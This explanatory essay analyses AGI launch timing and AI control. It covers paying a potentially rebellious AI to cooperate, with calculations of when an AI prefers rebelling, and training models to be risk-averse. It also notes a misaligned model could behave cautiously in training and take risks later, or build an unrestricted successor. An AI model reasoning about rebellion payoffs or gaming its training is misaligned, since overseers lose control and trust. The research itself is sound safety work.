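Suppose the AI has an even chance of rebelling successfully and would get nothing if it failed, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. The developer offers x dollars for cooperation, but the AI thinks the developer is only 51 percent likely to pay. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is a little over 393. Spread over time at a 10 percent yearly discount rate, $393 is about 10 cents a day.

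In general, if the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p and the developer would pay with probability q, the offer must exceed

(1/α) · ln[q / (q − p)].

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that the developer pays | Offer needed if α is 0.01 | Offer needed if α is 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 51 percent | $22 | $218,000 |
| 50 percent | 90 percent | $81 | $811,000 |
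| 50 percent | 51 percent | $393 | $3.9 million |
| 90 percent | 95 percent | $294 | $2.9 million |
| 95 percent | 90 percent | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

No payment will satisfy an AI that is more confident its rebellion would succeed than that the developer would keep its promise. The method therefore suits a first system that is powerful but unsure of winning, and would probably fail with a far stronger successor. The AI must also trust the developer, and fake offers in tests would give it reason to doubt the real ones, so Forethought recommends making public commitments and building a long record of paying.

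If a developer pays an AI and lets it spend the money as it likes, subject to some checks, the AI's purchases may reveal what it wants. That would help the developer find out whether the AI is misaligned.

Too much risk aversion causes other problems. An AI with an α of 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394, while a less risk-averse AI, with an α of 0.01, would cooperate. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might kill everyone to rule out a tiny chance of a hellish future. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare.

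### Training an AI to avoid gambles

Developers could train a model on examples of risk-averse choices or on a written description of a risk-averse character. They could also offer it small gambles for real money and reward the right choices. These choices are easy to grade, because anyone can use the utility function to calculate which option has the higher expected utility. But developers can only train on small gambles, and the model has to remain risk-averse when it could gain control of the world.

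*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether risk aversion learned from small gambles carries over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical choices with prizes far larger than the world economy. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2 percent of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70 percent. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52 percent, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran raised it to 39 percent.

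This is a large effect for so little training, but it is not nearly good enough. If an AI had an independent 70 percent chance of turning down each opportunity to rebel, it would turn down ten in a row less than 3 percent of the time.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead used a written description of a character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they were always given this description. The training situations were open-ended, on subjects from personal finance to charity, and included none of the numerical menus that Zhang and colleagues had used.

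The researchers changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger piece of work or requiring the model to act through a software tool. Across four kinds of risky choice, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the numerical menus. But on the two Gemma models, the direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

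Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, but all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. This could interfere with Forethought's idea of paying an AI for safety research several years later, when people can judge whether the work was good. A five-year delay raises the $394 payment only to about $633 at a 10 percent yearly discount rate, but a more impatient AI would want much more.

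Some frontier models are already slightly risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5 percent of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes, and about 15 percent at $10 million. This risk aversion is much milder than Forethought needs. Even with an α of 0.000001, an AI would trade an even chance of $10 million for a guaranteed $693,000, giving up 86 percent of the expected value.

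None of these experiments gave a model a real opportunity to take over. A misaligned model that understood its situation could also choose cautiously in training and take risks later. Thornley and MacAskill hope that models will learn risk aversion before they are capable of such deception, because risk aversion is a simple target and a rough approximation would be enough. That seems plausible, but the experiments do not test it.

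### An agent that hands over control

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a third design, in which the agent lets a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI, take over when the agent foresees a possible disaster. This design doesn't require the AI to turn down a chance to rebel.

The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its builders make it start out believing that a huge loss, −L, is also possible. As good rewards keep arriving, it becomes confident that familiar actions are safe. It has no such evidence about events that have never happened, so it treats them as possible causes of the loss. At each step, the agent does the following:

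1. It estimates the value of the best plan it can find.
2. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. Otherwise, it usually carries out its plan, but sometimes it lets a mentor take over at random, so that it can learn from what the mentor does.

If the agent thinks the probability of permanent disaster from now on is p, its plan is worth at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so it must hand over by the time p reaches 2/(L + 1). That threshold is about 0.2 percent if L is 1,000 and about 2 in a million if L is a million, so a larger L makes the agent more cautious.

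Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. They also prove that the agent will never cause certain events on its own initiative before a mentor has caused them. This safety guarantee covers any event that a computer program can recognize, provided that L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a fixed constant.

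The guarantee is strong, but it protects against a catastrophe only if the mentors would never cause one themselves. A program that recognizes "permanent loss of human control" might also be very long, and every extra bit doubles the L that the guarantee requires. Under the schedule in the proof, an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead would still spend about 70 percent of its time under a mentor after a million steps, although that share eventually falls toward zero.

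A bigger obstacle is that no computer can run the ideal agent, because it considers every environment that a program could describe. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they report no experiments. They also warn that the agent could build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. This gap is serious because companies already use AI to help build newer AI systems.

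### Starting with a small launch

The developer could first release whichever system it builds to a few hundred users. A small launch is a good way to find common failures. Suppose 300 people each give the system one task a day for 100 days, and none of the 30,000 tasks ends in a serious failure. The developer can then be about 95 percent confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar tasks. At that rate, a billion people giving the system one task a day could still see up to 100,000 serious failures daily.

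A small launch reveals much less about the system's aims. Every copy has the same aims, so running 30,000 tasks is closer to testing those aims once than 30,000 times. A misaligned system may also have no reason to misbehave until it has more power. Even without deception, behavior can change with the stakes, as it did in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. The paper gives the example of a hedge fund manager who lets a model invest a small sum before trusting it with the whole portfolio, which the model might handle quite differently.

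A safer design can make a small launch more informative. The developer could compare a predictor's forecasts with what happens, or watch what a risk-averse AI buys with its wages. A safer design can also make the launch easier to contain, since a predictor, for instance, needs no internet access.

### What a safer design gives up

A less dangerous system may also be less useful. Suppose a restricted system would prevent half as many deaths as the full one, and the developer could launch it today while research continues to halve the full system's risk each year. Waiting for the full system would then lose 0.38 percent of humanity a year instead of 0.76 percent, and the best wait would be two years instead of one. The total expected loss would be 1.26 percent, with 0.76 percent during the wait and 0.5 percent at the full launch, compared with 1.76 percent under the best plan without the restricted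 system.

The restricted system is therefore worth launching if it adds less than half a percentage point of risk. If it took six months to build, the limit would be about 0.31 points. If it prevented only a tenth as many deaths as the full system, the limit would be less than 0.1 points even if it were ready today.

It is hard to judge whether these designs could prevent half as many deaths. A predictor could suggest promising drugs, but people would have to carry out or approve much of the work. The agent with a mentor treats good surprises the same way as bad ones, so it might not be able to cure Alzheimer's disease if its mentor never could.

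Risk aversion could make an AI too timid for medical research, which depends on trying ideas that will probably fail. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an AI can be risk-averse about its own resources but willing to take risks with other people's. Hedge funds similarly use bonuses to get cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money.

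The reply is reasonable in principle, but the experiments give some reason to doubt it. Dhoot and colleagues found that an AI's risk aversion about its own money spread, in weaker form, to its choices about saving lives and earning money for a user. A developer would need to show that it can make an AI risk-averse about its own money without also making it risk-averse in what it does for others.

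Safer designs may also not stay safe for long. Someone could turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user might do this deliberately or by accident. The developer would also have a commercial reason to do it, because customers would save time by not having to approve each step. If the developer does so after a year, the main benefit of the safer design will have been an extra year to make agents safer.

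A rival could also launch an unrestricted agent. Risk-aversion training is easier to adopt under that pressure, because a company can add it to an existing model and it has barely reduced general ability in experiments so far. Scientist AI would be harder to adopt, because the long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting an existing frontier model to check what agents do, and a rival could use that check without giving up its agent.

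## How risk aversion changes the answer

Most of the calculations so far have ranked launch dates by expected value. Many people who would refuse to launch the 2 percent system would say they are risk-averse and that expected value leaves out what worries them. Risk aversion can mean that each extra year of life matters less than the one before, that bad outcomes deserve extra weight, that only the worst case matters, or that unknown odds are worse than known ones. The best launch date depends on which of these they mean, and it is sometimes earlier than the date with the highest expected value.

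### Extra years that matter less and less

People may not value 1,400 more years of life 35 times as much as 40 more years. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even with an extra $10,000 for winning. A person who valued every year equally would take the bet.

Economists represent this attitude with a curve that flattens as life gets longer. A common choice is

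u = (years of life)^(1 − γ),

where immediate death has a utility of zero and γ (gamma) measures how quickly the curve flattens. If γ is 0, every year counts equally. In the choice between 40 years without AGI and a gamble on 1,400, launching is better if the launch risk is below

1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ).

The last column of the table gives the best wait for the 2 percent system, assuming today's death rate, no discounting, and life after the launch as good as it is now.

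| γ | Highest acceptable risk, 40 years against 1,400 | Highest acceptable risk for doubling one's remaining life | Best wait for the 2 percent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 percent | 50 percent | 12 months |
| 0.26 | 93 percent | 40 percent | 17 months |
| 0.9 | 30 percent | 7 percent | 3.3 years |
| 0.99 | 3.5 percent | 0.7 percent | 3.6 years |

Studies of how people value length of life typically put γ between 0.15 and 0.35, according to Bostrom, who uses 0.26 as the middle value. At that level the acceptable risk hardly falls. To refuse a 2 percent risk in the choice between 40 years and 1,400, a person would need a γ above 0.994. Such a person considers 1,400 years only 2 percent better than 40, which may sound reasonable. But the curve is nearly as flat for short lives. With one day left to live, the same person would turn down an operation that offered 40 more years at a 6 percent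 risk of death. Hardly anyone is like that. (If γ is 1 or more, the usual version of the curve makes immediate death infinitely bad, and the person could never cross a street.)

A curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off completely avoids this absurdity. With u = 1 − e^(−0.098 × years), a person with 40 years left would refuse any risk above 2 percent in exchange for 1,400 years, while a person with one day left would accept almost any risk to get 40 years. Anyone with this curve must also value the next seven years half as much as an endless life. Some people may believe this, but it is a strong view about the value of a long life, and it does not follow from a general dislike of gambling.

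Raising γ affects the acceptable risk much more than the best wait. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the acceptable risk falls from 30 to 3.5 percent, while the best wait grows by about four months. The wait changes so little because research has removed most of the risk by then, and further waiting can remove very little.

Bostrom's own tables show the same pattern. He assumes a 3 percent discount rate, a death rate of 1 in 40, and a life twice as good after the launch.

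| Starting risk | Share of the risk removed each year | γ = 0 | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50 percent | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 5 percent | 50 percent | Launch at once | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | Launch at once | 2 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 1.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |
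| 50 percent | 1 percent | Launch at once | 12 months | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |

Risk aversion lengthens most of these waits, but it does not make the launches very safe. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a developer with a γ of 0.26 waits 1.1 years and then launches at a risk of 17.9 percent.

Some of the waits are also artifacts of the curve's shape. When research removes only 0.1 percent of a 20 percent risk each year, Bostrom's best wait is 3.1 days, far too short for any useful research. He gets this wait because the curve is extremely steep near zero, so the first few days of remaining life are worth a great deal, and the planner wants everyone to have them before the gamble. For the 2 percent system, with a γ of 0.26 and the rest of Bostrom's settings, the best wait is a few minutes.

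### Growth against extinction

AGI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for that. Jones, an economist at Stanford, first imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society should run it for another year as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

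where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so the multiple is about 6. A 1 percent risk is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. Growth adds 10 percent, so society should start. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the loss would be 12 percent, and society should never start.

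As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they value their lives at more dollars, so at some point they should stop. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same utility, they stop after 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk has reached 33 percent. Jones also uses a curve like the one above, but γ now measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, people stop after 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4 percent. If it is 3, they stop after 2.4 years and accept 2 percent.

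The answers differ so much because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With a γ of 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 today, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Death has a utility of zero, and the 7 sets how much better life is than death. Without it, every life would have negative utility and so be worse than death.

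In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once and then enjoys the benefits. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. This table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite wealth | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent | 95 percent |
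| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent | 27 percent |

If growth is the only benefit, the 2 percent system is worth launching when γ is 2 but not quite worth launching when γ is 3. Infinite wealth adds little in either case because of the ceiling on utility. But if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, even the most risk-averse society in the table would accept a risk above 26 percent. Someone who is very cautious about money can still accept a large risk of death for a much longer life, because extra consumption makes each year only slightly better, while a longer life adds whole years of utility.

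Caring more about the distant future makes both results more extreme. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth at a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length. If lives double in length, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all future generations live longer. The 91 percent figure is a poor guide for a developer because the society in Jones's model must choose between AI now and no AI at all. A society that discounts the future so little would lose almost nothing by waiting for a safer system. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) adds safety progress to the model, and the corrected calculations include cases in which some pause is best.

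### Why two similar models disagree

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find far lower limits than Jones with a similar utility function. They suppose that AI takes over economic decisions and that growth rises to 30 percent a year. With a 3 percent discount rate, their planner accepts a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2. (Their text prints 0.0028 percent for the middle case, but 0.0028 is the probability itself.)

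They also calculate how long humanity would have to survive with AI, if extinction were certain to follow, for the planner to prefer having it. The threshold is about 42 years under logarithmic utility and 196 years if γ is 1.5. A planner with logarithmic utility would therefore accept extinction after about 42 years in exchange for rapidly growing wealth until then, which is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility here.

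The very low limits are hard to trust too. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the least a person needs to survive, and give that minimum a utility of zero. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, as if an American could live on roughly a dollar a year. Utility is then so close to its maximum that more wealth can barely raise it. At a γ of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If we raise the minimum until a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, their formula gives an acceptable risk of about 16 percent at a γ of 1.5 and about 8 percent at a γ of 2. Most of the extreme caution therefore comes from the assumed minimum rather than from risk aversion.

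### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Society can also pay to make AI safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

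In the main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at 2 percent, the best plan is to spend 23.2 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 1.2 percent.

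These sums are enormous and depend on guesses about how well the spending works. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In about a third, it was zero, typically because the risk was tiny or the spending ineffective.

The main result counts only people alive now and doesn't require a special aversion to extinction, because people already value their lives highly. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes without appeal to the distant future. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. In their model with logarithmic utility and the growth and discount rates above, it would be worth permanently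 giving up about a third of all consumption to remove a 2 percent risk of immediate extinction.

Jones assumes in this paper that AI will arrive no matter how much society spends. The results therefore support a much larger safety budget, but they do not settle whether the developer should also wait.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational person can value every extra year equally and still dislike gambles. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

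u(worst) + r(p) · [u(best) − u(worst)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. A risk-neutral person uses r(p) = p. A risk-averse person might use r(p) = p². A launch with a 98 percent chance of success then gets a weight of 96 percent, so a 2 percent risk counts like a 4 percent one.

Suppose the developer applies these weights to the catastrophe and treats deaths during the delay as a certain loss. The total loss is then equivalent to 3.96 percent of humanity if it launches today, 2.75 percent after one year, 2.52 percent after two and 2.78 percent after three. The developer should therefore wait two years instead of one.

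But each person also risks dying during the delay. Someone alive today benefits only if they live until the launch and the launch goes well. The chance of both is 98.0 percent if the launch is today, 98.2 percent if it is in one year and just under 98.0 percent if it is in two. Squaring these numbers doesn't change their order, so a one-year wait is still best. A developer that is risk-averse on behalf of each person should therefore wait one year, and one that is risk-averse about the total number of deaths should wait two.

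The choice between one and two years depends on whether it is worse for everyone to die together than for the same expected number of people to die separately. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the deaths of 10 percent of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research that supports those who disagree. A population can replace individuals who die separately, but no one is left to replace a population that dies all at once. This explains why we may have evolved to fear shared risks more, but it doesn't show that we are right to. Someone who thinks extinction is worse because it also ends humanity's future can count that loss directly instead of giving extra weight to shared risks.

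Squaring the probability of success is also much too mild to rule out a launch. In the choice between 40 years and 1,400, it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 83 percent. To refuse a 2 percent risk in the same choice, a person would have to raise the probability of success to about the 176th power. They would then treat a 0.1 percent risk like a 16 percent one, which would make ordinary life almost impossible.

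Critics of Buchak's theory object that a person who follows it may refuse free information. A developer who followed it might decline to look at the result of a safety test even if the test took no time or money. Buchak accepts that this can happen and argues that it can be rational. But this is awkward in a rule for deciding when to launch AGI, since new information is one of the best reasons to wait.

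### Worst cases and unknown odds

Maximin, the rule in Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle, is an extreme form of caution that compares options only by their worst outcomes. The worst outcome of a launch is extinction, but humanity could also die out during a delay. If all extinctions are equally bad, maximin ranks the two options equally, so the developer can't use it to choose between them.

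We could break the tie by saying that extinction next year is worse than extinction in ten years. Maximin then favors waiting this year and every year after, even if the launch risk falls to one in a billion. Because the rule ignores probabilities, safety research can't change what it recommends unless the research removes the risk entirely.

Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, is less extreme. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each color, and nobody knows the mix in the other. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins, even though they have no reason to think either color is more common in the second. In one formal version of this attitude, people list all the probabilities they can't rule out and judge each option by its expected value under the least favorable ones.

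Suppose the developer thinks the launch risk could be anything from 1 to 4 percent, but is sure that research will halve it each year. Under this rule, it should act as if the risk were 4 percent and wait two years.

Now suppose the developer also can't rule out that research will achieve nothing. In the least favorable case, launching today still loses 4 percent of humanity in expectation. Waiting a year loses 4.76 percent, because people die during the delay and the risk stays the same. The ambiguity-averse developer should therefore launch today. Distrust of uncertain estimates favors delay when the uncertainty is mostly about the system, but it can favor an immediate launch when the value of waiting is also very uncertain.

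*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies a similar worst-case standard to regulation. A promise to limit both danger and delay counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of research productivity the regulator can't rule out.

### Risk aversion about humanity's whole future

Risk aversion can even make extinction look attractive. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022) applies Buchak's theory to everything that might happen if humanity survives. The future could contain vast amounts of happiness or misery. A long and terrible future may be worse than extinction, so someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer extinction to the risk of such a future.

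Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a good long future has a value of 1 and a terrible one has a value of −10. A risk-neutral person prefers survival to extinction as long as the chance of a terrible future is below 9.1 percent. For a risk-averse person who squares the probability of the good future and gives the remaining weight to the terrible one, the limit falls to about 4.7 percent. If the chance is 7 percent, the risk-neutral person prefers survival and the risk-averse person prefers extinction.

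Pettigrew uses this argument to challenge people who want to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of the far future. If they are also risk-averse, their own reasoning may imply that they should hasten extinction. A risk-averse developer who accepted the argument might be less afraid of a system that could kill everyone than a risk-neutral developer would be, even though risk aversion usually favors caution about AGI.

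One reply is that terrible futures are much less likely than good ones, because people generally try to avoid misery. This seems reasonable, but the argument can still hold if terrible futures are bad enough. If the terrible future were 100 times as bad as the good one is good, a 0.5 percent chance of it would be enough for the risk-averse person to prefer extinction.

A better reply is that the odds of a bad future aren't fixed if humanity survives. People who see the world getting worse can try to change course, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Pettigrew's argument would still work if people were likely to lose that ability, for example under a permanent dictatorship. In that case, the sensible response for a risk-averse developer is to avoid building a system that could make a dictatorship permanent.

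Many people will reject the conclusion more directly, because they think killing everyone alive to prevent possible future misery would be a monstrous crime, whatever the expected value. Anyone who thinks this rejects the idea that adding up value across all possible futures, with or without risk aversion, settles what to do. A person-affecting view also blocks most of the argument, since it doesn't count the misery of people who may never exist.

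### Whose attitude should decide

A surgeon deciding whether to recommend a dangerous operation should consider the patient's attitude to risk, not their own. Similarly, an AGI developer should consider the attitudes of the people its decision affects, but there are billions of them and they disagree about how much risk to accept.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in wealth. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption. If AI raised growth to 10 percent at an extinction risk of 2 percent a year, this person would want to use AI, because the risk is as bad as losing 5 percent of consumption. The average American would refuse, and someone who consumes five times the average would refuse even a 1 percent risk.

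Growiec and Prettner doubt that wealthy technology executives are among the most cautious people in the world, as this reasoning implies they should be. They think that the few political leaders and heads of AI companies who are likely to make the decision have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Their evidence is how these people have lived and what they say in public, which is suggestive but not a measurement. They also think competition may push these people to gamble anyway. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, argues that, regardless of personality, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

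In the 2017 article *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This is a sensible default when one option is clearly safe. For example, a guide who doesn't know how a group feels about danger should take the safer path.

No launch decision is safe for everyone. Suppose an 85-year-old has a 10 percent chance of dying this year. If the developer launches today, when the system carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, this person has a 98 percent chance of surviving to benefit from it, compared with about 89 percent if the developer waits a year. A healthy 20-year-old with a yearly death risk of 0.07 percent does best if the developer waits about 4.3 years. Extreme caution therefore favors launching now for the 85-year-old's sake but waiting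 for the 20-year-old's. Buchak's rule can't settle a conflict between people who face different dangers.

The developer still has no right to set the launch date by its own attitude to risk. It could publish the launch dates that follow from several reasonable attitudes and let a public body choose among them. Until such a body exists, a developer that is less cautious than most people has more reason to defer to them than one that is more cautious. If the less cautious developer launches, everyone has to live with its choice, whereas a more cautious developer can hold back its own system without preventing others from launching theirs.

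## How far a low risk estimate can be trusted

The developer in the worked example waits about a year because its staff put the launch risk at 2 percent. If the real figure were 4 percent, it should wait two years. The staff may have made mistakes, so the developer needs to know whether their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

### When the argument has a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate comes from an argument and holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

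P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose the staff's argument puts the risk at 2 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 20 percent. The total risk is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8 percent. More than half of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

A mistake could also mean that the system is safer than the staff think. But an estimate of 2 percent can be at most 2 percentage points too high, while it can be up to 98 points too low.

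An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. For an AGI, the theory might be an account of how training shapes a system's aims, and the model might include the assumption that tests resemble the world after launch. If the theory has a 96 percent chance of being adequate, the model 95 percent and the calculations 99 percent, the argument has about a 90 percent chance of being sound. A 10 percent chance of a flaw seems low, if anything, because nobody understands the aims of AI systems as well as physicists understood nuclear reactions in 1954.

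If research halves the whole risk each year, a developer facing 3.8 percent should wait two years. But researchers who share the mistake may work on the wrong problem. If their work halves the 2 percent each year but doesn't reduce the 20 percent, the best wait is still one year. The possibility of a flaw therefore justifies a longer delay only if someone uses the time to look for one.

### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

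Physicists faced a similar problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven. Some people feared that its collisions might create "strange matter", which could convert the planet into more strange matter. The main reply was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, often at higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived them. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

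That analysis had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The safety case did contain an error, which was to give too much weight to the Earth's survival as evidence, since nobody could observe a universe in which their own planet had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the error was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

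The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was better because it had several layers. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. Any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have shown charged black holes to be harmless. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The physicists published no probability of disaster, though one mentioned a figure below 10^−40 in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a small number means little when the estimate is far more likely than that to be wrong.

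An AGI developer can also lower the risk by adding a second argument. If that argument also had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the two failed for different reasons, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time, and the total risk would fall from 3.8 to about 2.2 percent. The benefit is smaller when the arguments share an assumption. For example, two sets of tests that both assume the system behaves the same when nobody is watching could both fail if it doesn't, so together they are little better than one argument.

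Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, they write, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the worry about tiny probabilities hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. For the same reason, small doubts about an argument matter less here than they did for the colliders. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would raise the developer's risk estimate only from 2 percent to 2.02 percent.

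### The most optimistic developer decides

If several developers could launch, the first to do so will tend to be one that underestimates the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each person follows their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) introduces the problem with the similar winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

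Suppose five developers have finished similar systems and should all wait a year before launching them. Each makes an honest, independent estimate of the launch risk, and each has a 20 percent chance of underestimating it enough to launch today. The chance that at least one launches today is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, even though none of them is reckless or trying to beat the others.

The table compares three rules for deciding. In its last column, the systems are ready to launch, and each developer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking that they are not.

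| Rule for the five developers | Chance of launching too early | Chance of wrongly holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may launch | 67 percent | 0.03 percent |
| A majority must agree | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| All must agree | 0.03 percent | 67 percent |

Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer decides. A majority vote avoids both problems fairly well.

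To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. The developers could share their evidence and decide together. If they can't talk, each could demand stronger evidence than it would if it were the only developer. In the example, each of the five would have to cut its chance of launching too early from 20 percent to about 4 percent to keep the chance that at least one does so at 20 percent, the same as for a single developer. They could also agree to defer to a group decision or a public body, even when they privately disagree with it.

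A developer can also learn from what other developers choose. Suppose it starts with no opinion, judges that its system is ready, and then finds that the other four have studied the same system and would wait. If all five are equally reliable, the odds are 64 to 1 that waiting is right.

Real developers are less independent than this. They use similar methods and read the same research, so they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence as a result. A developer may also have good evidence about its own system that the others lack. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and says that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else. That is a fair warning about everyday disputes, where a lone dissenter is sometimes right and others can often undo the harm if not, but it is a much weaker defense of an irreversible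 launch.

### What the experts estimate

The developer could compare its 2 percent with outside estimates, but recent surveys asked about very different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Participants saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of risk, those with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level began at about a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

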